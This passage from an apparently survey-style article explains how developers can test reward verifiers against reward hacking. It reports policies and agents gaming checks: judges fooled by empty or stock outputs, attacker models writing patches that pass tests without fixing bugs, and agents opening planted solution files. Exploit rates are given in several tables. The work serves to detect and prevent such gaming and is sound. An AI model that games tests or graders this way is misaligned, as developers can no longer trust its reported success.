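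They call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of this compression, which is too strong for the cases here, since several showed no hacking over hundreds of steps. The theory explains why a hack may exist but doesn't predict whether a given policy will find it. Careful design removes the hacks a developer can foresee, and the result with the fine-tuned judge suggests that some will remain.

### Small models, mostly Qwen

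Almost all of this evidence comes from small Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that the policies in their survey rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results depended on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. They found no studies that trained agents with verifiers. The video, slide and phone agents were trained this way, but only the video study has a comparison run for its added check.

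Qwen models may also have seen the benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison run has the same contamination, so it doesn't necessarily make one reward look better than another. But small gains are hard to interpret, because a model that has memorised the problems can improve for reasons unrelated to the check. The evidence of harm is stronger, because contamination can't explain why a policy answers in brackets.

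It is hard to say how the results would change with the much larger models companies now train. A stronger policy can earn more reward by doing the task as intended, which should reduce the incentive to hack. But it can also find hacks that a 7B model would not. In Helff and colleagues' logic task, GPT-5-mini gamed the checker more often when it reasoned for longer.

Some predictors depend less on the model than others. A summed score grows with the number of steps for any policy, and a fallback always receives the nonsense that the rules reject. But whether and how soon a policy finds a particular hack depends on what it already tends to write, so a check that was safe with Qwen2.5-7B may not be safe with another model.

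## How to test a verifier before training against it

A verifier's safety depends on the policy, so a developer has to test the verifier again for each new model. It makes sense to start with outputs that a person can type in a few minutes and finish with a short training run. There is evidence for each kind of test, but nobody has run the whole sequence and measured how much hacking it prevents.

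Each test should use the complete reward, including the way it combines its checks. For example, the style check on an agent's messages is harmless when used as a veto, but it would reward politeness if used as a fallback.

### Outputs that do no work

The first test is to submit outputs that don't attempt the task, such as an empty string, a single symbol, a copy of the prompt, a stock opening phrase or random characters. For an agent, the equivalents are stopping immediately and repeating one harmless tool call until the turns run out. None of these should receive any reward. This test alone would have exposed the judge that rewarded "Thought Process:" and the slide agent's endless reviews.

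Some well-regarded verifiers accept responses that make no attempt at the task. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted responses containing only punctuation, such as a colon, on up to 35% of questions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some of these tasks, the right decision is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. The verifier mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent that never looked at the booking passes.

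The developer should record each string's acceptance rate separately, because an average can hide one string that the verifier nearly always accepts. They can then compare the highest rate with how often the policy solves the problems.

A low acceptance rate is only mildly reassuring. In the 13-pattern test, the judge that the policy hacked and a judge that it did not hack accepted lone symbols at similar rates. The test also misses hacks that resemble real work, such as a plan with no solution or a GPU kernel for a trivial part of the task.

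### Known-good outputs, altered

Another way to test a verifier is to change a correct output. The verifier should reject the output if the change makes it wrong and accept it if the change doesn't affect correctness. The tester knows the right verdict in advance, so nobody has to label the changed outputs.

Froger and colleagues wrote such unit tests for Gaia2, the simulated phone. They altered the reference actions in ways they knew would keep the attempt valid or make it invalid, then checked whether the verifier agreed. As an invented example, sending two unrelated emails in the opposite order should still pass, but sending one of them to the wrong person should fail.

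These tests are quick to rerun after every change to the verifier. But as Froger and colleagues point out, the tests catch only behaviour that the tester anticipated, and an altered reference may look nothing like a real agent's work, so the team also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. When they used those labels to test the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in place of Llama, recall dropped from 0.95 to 0.89, perhaps because they had written the prompts for Llama. A developer who changes the verifier's language model should therefore repeat the tests.

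In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in mathematics without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently. A verifier that rejects such a rewrite has certainly made a mistake. Xin tested four rule checkers, scoring each only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that got a verdict |
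|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three stages (string, numeric, symbolic) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, and the two settings disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures with the LaTeX setting, so a developer could remove many of them by tidying the answer before comparing it.

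The three-stage checker never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of them. A tester should count crashes and timeouts separately, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise seem to have no false positives.

Xin also created wrong answers by changing the correct number by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them, but the three-stage checker accepted them whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. Its overall false-positive rate was 16% because 16% of the test answers were 10,000 or more. A test set of school arithmetic with answers below 10,000 would have shown no errors.

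Accepting wrong answers usually harms training more than rejecting correct ones, since policies can often learn to avoid a format that the checker rejects. Xin trained no policies, and real outputs don't contain each kind of rewrite equally often, so the acceptance rates can't predict how much training would suffer.

The same idea works for graders of scientific results. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took reference outputs for 40 tasks, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, and damaged them in 780 ways, for instance by scaling them or shuffling their rows. Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing clearly wrong, and four accepted values outside their stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, and passed a result whose main findings had become "not a number".

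An AI attacker with up to an hour per task had already tried four of these five faulty graders and failed to fool any of them. An attacker looks for shortcuts, so it can overlook a tolerance that is too loose.

### A loose checker against a strict one

If there are no reference outputs to alter, a tester can compare two verifiers on the same generated outputs. Software engineers call this kind of mass testing fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates hundreds of flawed outputs, runs each through the verifier and a stricter version of it, and logs every disagreement. A person then reviews the outputs that only the original verifier accepts.

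Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. They contained the kinds of mistakes people make in short scripts, such as taking the first number in a response as the answer. They accepted 83% of the wrong outputs for arithmetic, 87% for tool calls and 56% for short programs.

Adding checks one at a time showed which ones mattered. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. For tool calls, checking the tool's name cut the rate only from 87% to 75%, while checking the arguments halved the remaining errors.

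The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong outputs, but Ray had written them with the same bugs in mind, so this result is weak evidence about unknown bugs. A test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs labelled as wrong. All ten contained the right number without marking it as the final answer, which some developers wouldn't count as an error. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60.

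Ray describes the fall in total acceptances, from 50 to 40 outputs out of 100, as the price of strictness. But both checkers accepted all 40 correct outputs, so the ten that the stricter one gave up were exactly the ones labelled wrong. If strictness has a price, it will show up on valid formats that the test didn't include. (The stricter checker did fail to parse 24 outputs, compared with 10 for Math-Verify.)

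In the same test, a validator for tool calls rejected all 80 faulty calls. It couldn't parse any of them, so the perfect score is no evidence that it can distinguish good calls from bad ones.

### An attacker

A developer can find errors that nobody has listed by asking a capable language model to earn the reward without doing the task. Rajan did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, the model received the bug report, the tests and the start of the correct patch, then proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

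A patch that passes might also be correct, so Rajan ran each passing patch and the correct patch on 6 to 12 inputs and counted as exploits only those that behaved differently. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. On three of them, the only patches that passed were the correct one, which lowers the figure to 22.4%. The problem was worse when the attacker could not see the correct patch, and 31% of its supposed exploits were that same patch.

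| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the correct one | Tasks where it differs on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, correct patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is probably closer to the rate of real errors, since two good patches may handle an unusual input differently. In either column, the stronger attacker succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one with the same information. A clean result against an attacker weaker than the policy is therefore weak evidence that the verifier will withstand the policy. Repeating the attack also finds more hackable tasks. Three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28, for a total of 35 different tasks.

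Even a strong attacker misses errors that ordinary attempts run into. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attack found hackable tests for 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard for tasks whose tests didn't already have a repair. Twelve of these patches, across eight tasks, were wrong. Model reviewers made the final judgement under strict rules, so there may be more wrong patches.

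### Repairs that still accept honest work

An attack is useful only if the developer can fix what it finds without rejecting correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct patch. Using these tests unchanged would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

Asking another model to approve the tests did not solve this. A judge said that a test blocked its exploit in 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code, and it was right in only 31. One repair loop discarded tests that failed on the correct patch and cost just $3.60 in model calls. Its judge reported that 5 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed 2. (A mix-up in the data had also aimed most of the tests at the wrong exploits.)

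Rajan applied a stricter standard to later repairs, requiring each test to pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one when run. In a public set of training data for coding agents, 290 of 324 wrong patches got a test that met this standard.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates the cycle of attack and repair. The method first moves the verifier to a separate sandbox and copies only the agent's finished files there. One model then attacks the verifier while reading its code, and another repairs the flaws those attacks exploit. The loop keeps a repair only if it passes a review, known-good solutions still pass the verifier, and a fresh model can still solve the task honestly.

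GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, did the hardening on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Stronger models then attacked the result. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5.

| Attempt | Original tasks | Verifier moved to its own sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
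| Attack with publicly known exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Even before any repairs, separating the verifier stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without hints. But an attacker that could read the verifier's code still succeeded most of the time after hardening. A policy in training normally can't read that code, but it gets thousands of tries with a score after each one, so it may find more successful attacks than an attacker with no hints.

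The conditions on repairs were worth keeping. In a simpler version that gathered attacks first and repaired once, dropping the conditions cut honest success from 93.8% to 83.0%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured which protections help most. Thirteen models did multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs in environments where they could find shortcuts. The table shows the share of runs with an exploit.

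| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check after each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure stopped its usual share of exploits regardless of the others, all four together would leave about 1.3%. The measured figure was slightly lower, at 0.8%, so the measures don't merely block the same exploits. Task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%.

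Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, and all 13 models exploited them more often. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and OpenAI's o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. An environment that looks safe on easy tasks therefore needs another test at the difficulty the policy will train on. Thaman tested released models, most of them now old, so nobody knows whether the same protections would work while a policy trains against them.

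### Planted hacks

A developer also needs to know how readily the policy takes a shortcut when it finds one. The developer can test this by planting a shortcut and logging whether the policy uses it, which avoids relying on a judge to recognise cheating.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder with the solution and tests to each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks and recorded every access to those files. They ran each agent with no warning and with each of four increasingly detailed warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

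| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that information may leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

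The second column of figures is the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't describe a loophole that nobody has found yet. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and did not help with Gemini.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the published note only describes the contents, so an agent could reasonably take the files for reference material. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the files and offered to start again without them.

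The method detects only the planted hack, so the rates are lower bounds on total cheating. They also don't predict other hacks well. GLM-5.2 opened the files more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, but it cheated the least of the four on a benchmark of impossible coding tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced the method in simple games, likewise found that a model's rate for one type of hack did not predict its rate for another. Planting several types is therefore worthwhile.

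Planted hacks should go into separate test episodes, because rewarding their use during training would teach the policy to cheat. If the policy uses them more often as training continues, that can serve as a warning.

### A pilot with a trusted oracle

The most informative test is a short training run in which both the training reward and an oracle score the policy's outputs. The oracle needs information from outside the run, because the developer can't tell hacks from correct outputs using the training record alone. The developer should also do the same run without the added verifier, for comparison.

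Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and these samples predicted well which tests would reward wrong programs during training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives.

During the pilot, the most important figure is the gap between the training reward and the oracle's score on the same outputs. Simple measures such as output length, the number of unfinished attempts and the share of near-identical answers also help, as does the share of groups in which every output gets the same score. Arunkumar and colleagues combined this last measure with selection error and the direction of the verifier's errors to predict the kind of failure.

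A pilot can easily end too soon to catch a hack. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, self-praise started late, but hacking started sooner when the bonus was larger. Weighting the added check more heavily in the pilot might therefore expose a hack earlier, though nobody has tested this as a way to screen verifiers.

### What an audit of accepted outputs can show

An oracle is often too slow or expensive to score everything, so developers audit a sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted. Suppose an audit of *n* independent outputs finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the audit at 95% confidence:

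$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 outputs, the limit is 1.0%, but only if the outputs are independent. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems, found no errors in 209 audited variants, which gives a limit of 1.4%. Some variants came from the same original problem and could share a mistake. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%.

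It is also better to audit 300 of the fallback's own acceptances than 300 drawn at random from all acceptances. In the invented mathematics example, the fallback made about 6% of all acceptances, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 18 of them. Finding no errors in 18 outputs shows only that the fallback's error rate is below about 15%.

Mistakes by the auditor weaken the result further. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, the limit for 300 outputs doubles to 2%. This is a realistic worry. For Rajan, two models reviewed the same 169 rewarded patches, all of which had behaved differently from the correct fix. One model judged 60 patches wrong and the other 88, but both judged only 56 of the same patches wrong.

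The audit's biggest limitation is that it measures only the current policy. Suppose one accepted output in 1,000 contains a trigger that makes the verifier accept any answer. An audit of 300 accepted outputs would miss the trigger 74% of the time. If training then raised the odds of that trigger by 5% per step relative to other accepted outputs, half of all accepted outputs would contain it after about 140 steps. The first audit's error rate would have been accurate, but it would not have predicted this collapse.

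Small, frequent audits catch hacks better than one large audit at the start. Once hacks make up 5% of accepted outputs, a random sample of 60 will include at least one hack about 95% of the time.

### When to stop

A developer should choose the stopping rule before the run, because a rising training reward makes it tempting to explain away bad signs, as the slide agent's developers did.

Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong at the start, or about 6 in an audit of 300. One possible rule is to pause training if a later audit of 300 finds at least 15. If the rate were still 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 500 audits. If the rate had risen to 8%, it would trigger a pause about 98% of the time.

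Training is also worth pausing if the training reward keeps rising while the oracle's score falls, if the length of outputs changes suddenly, or if the policy uses a planted hack more often. The developer can then read a sample of recent outputs, return to a checkpoint from before the change and repair the verifier. Continuing from the latest checkpoint is riskier, because the policy has already learned the hack and may use it wherever the repair is incomplete.

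The audits have to continue throughout the run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training organisations of AI agents in a large collection of environments. The developers audited the environments before the run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some environments leaked the answer through test feedback or a project's version history, and others contained tasks that could not work as written.
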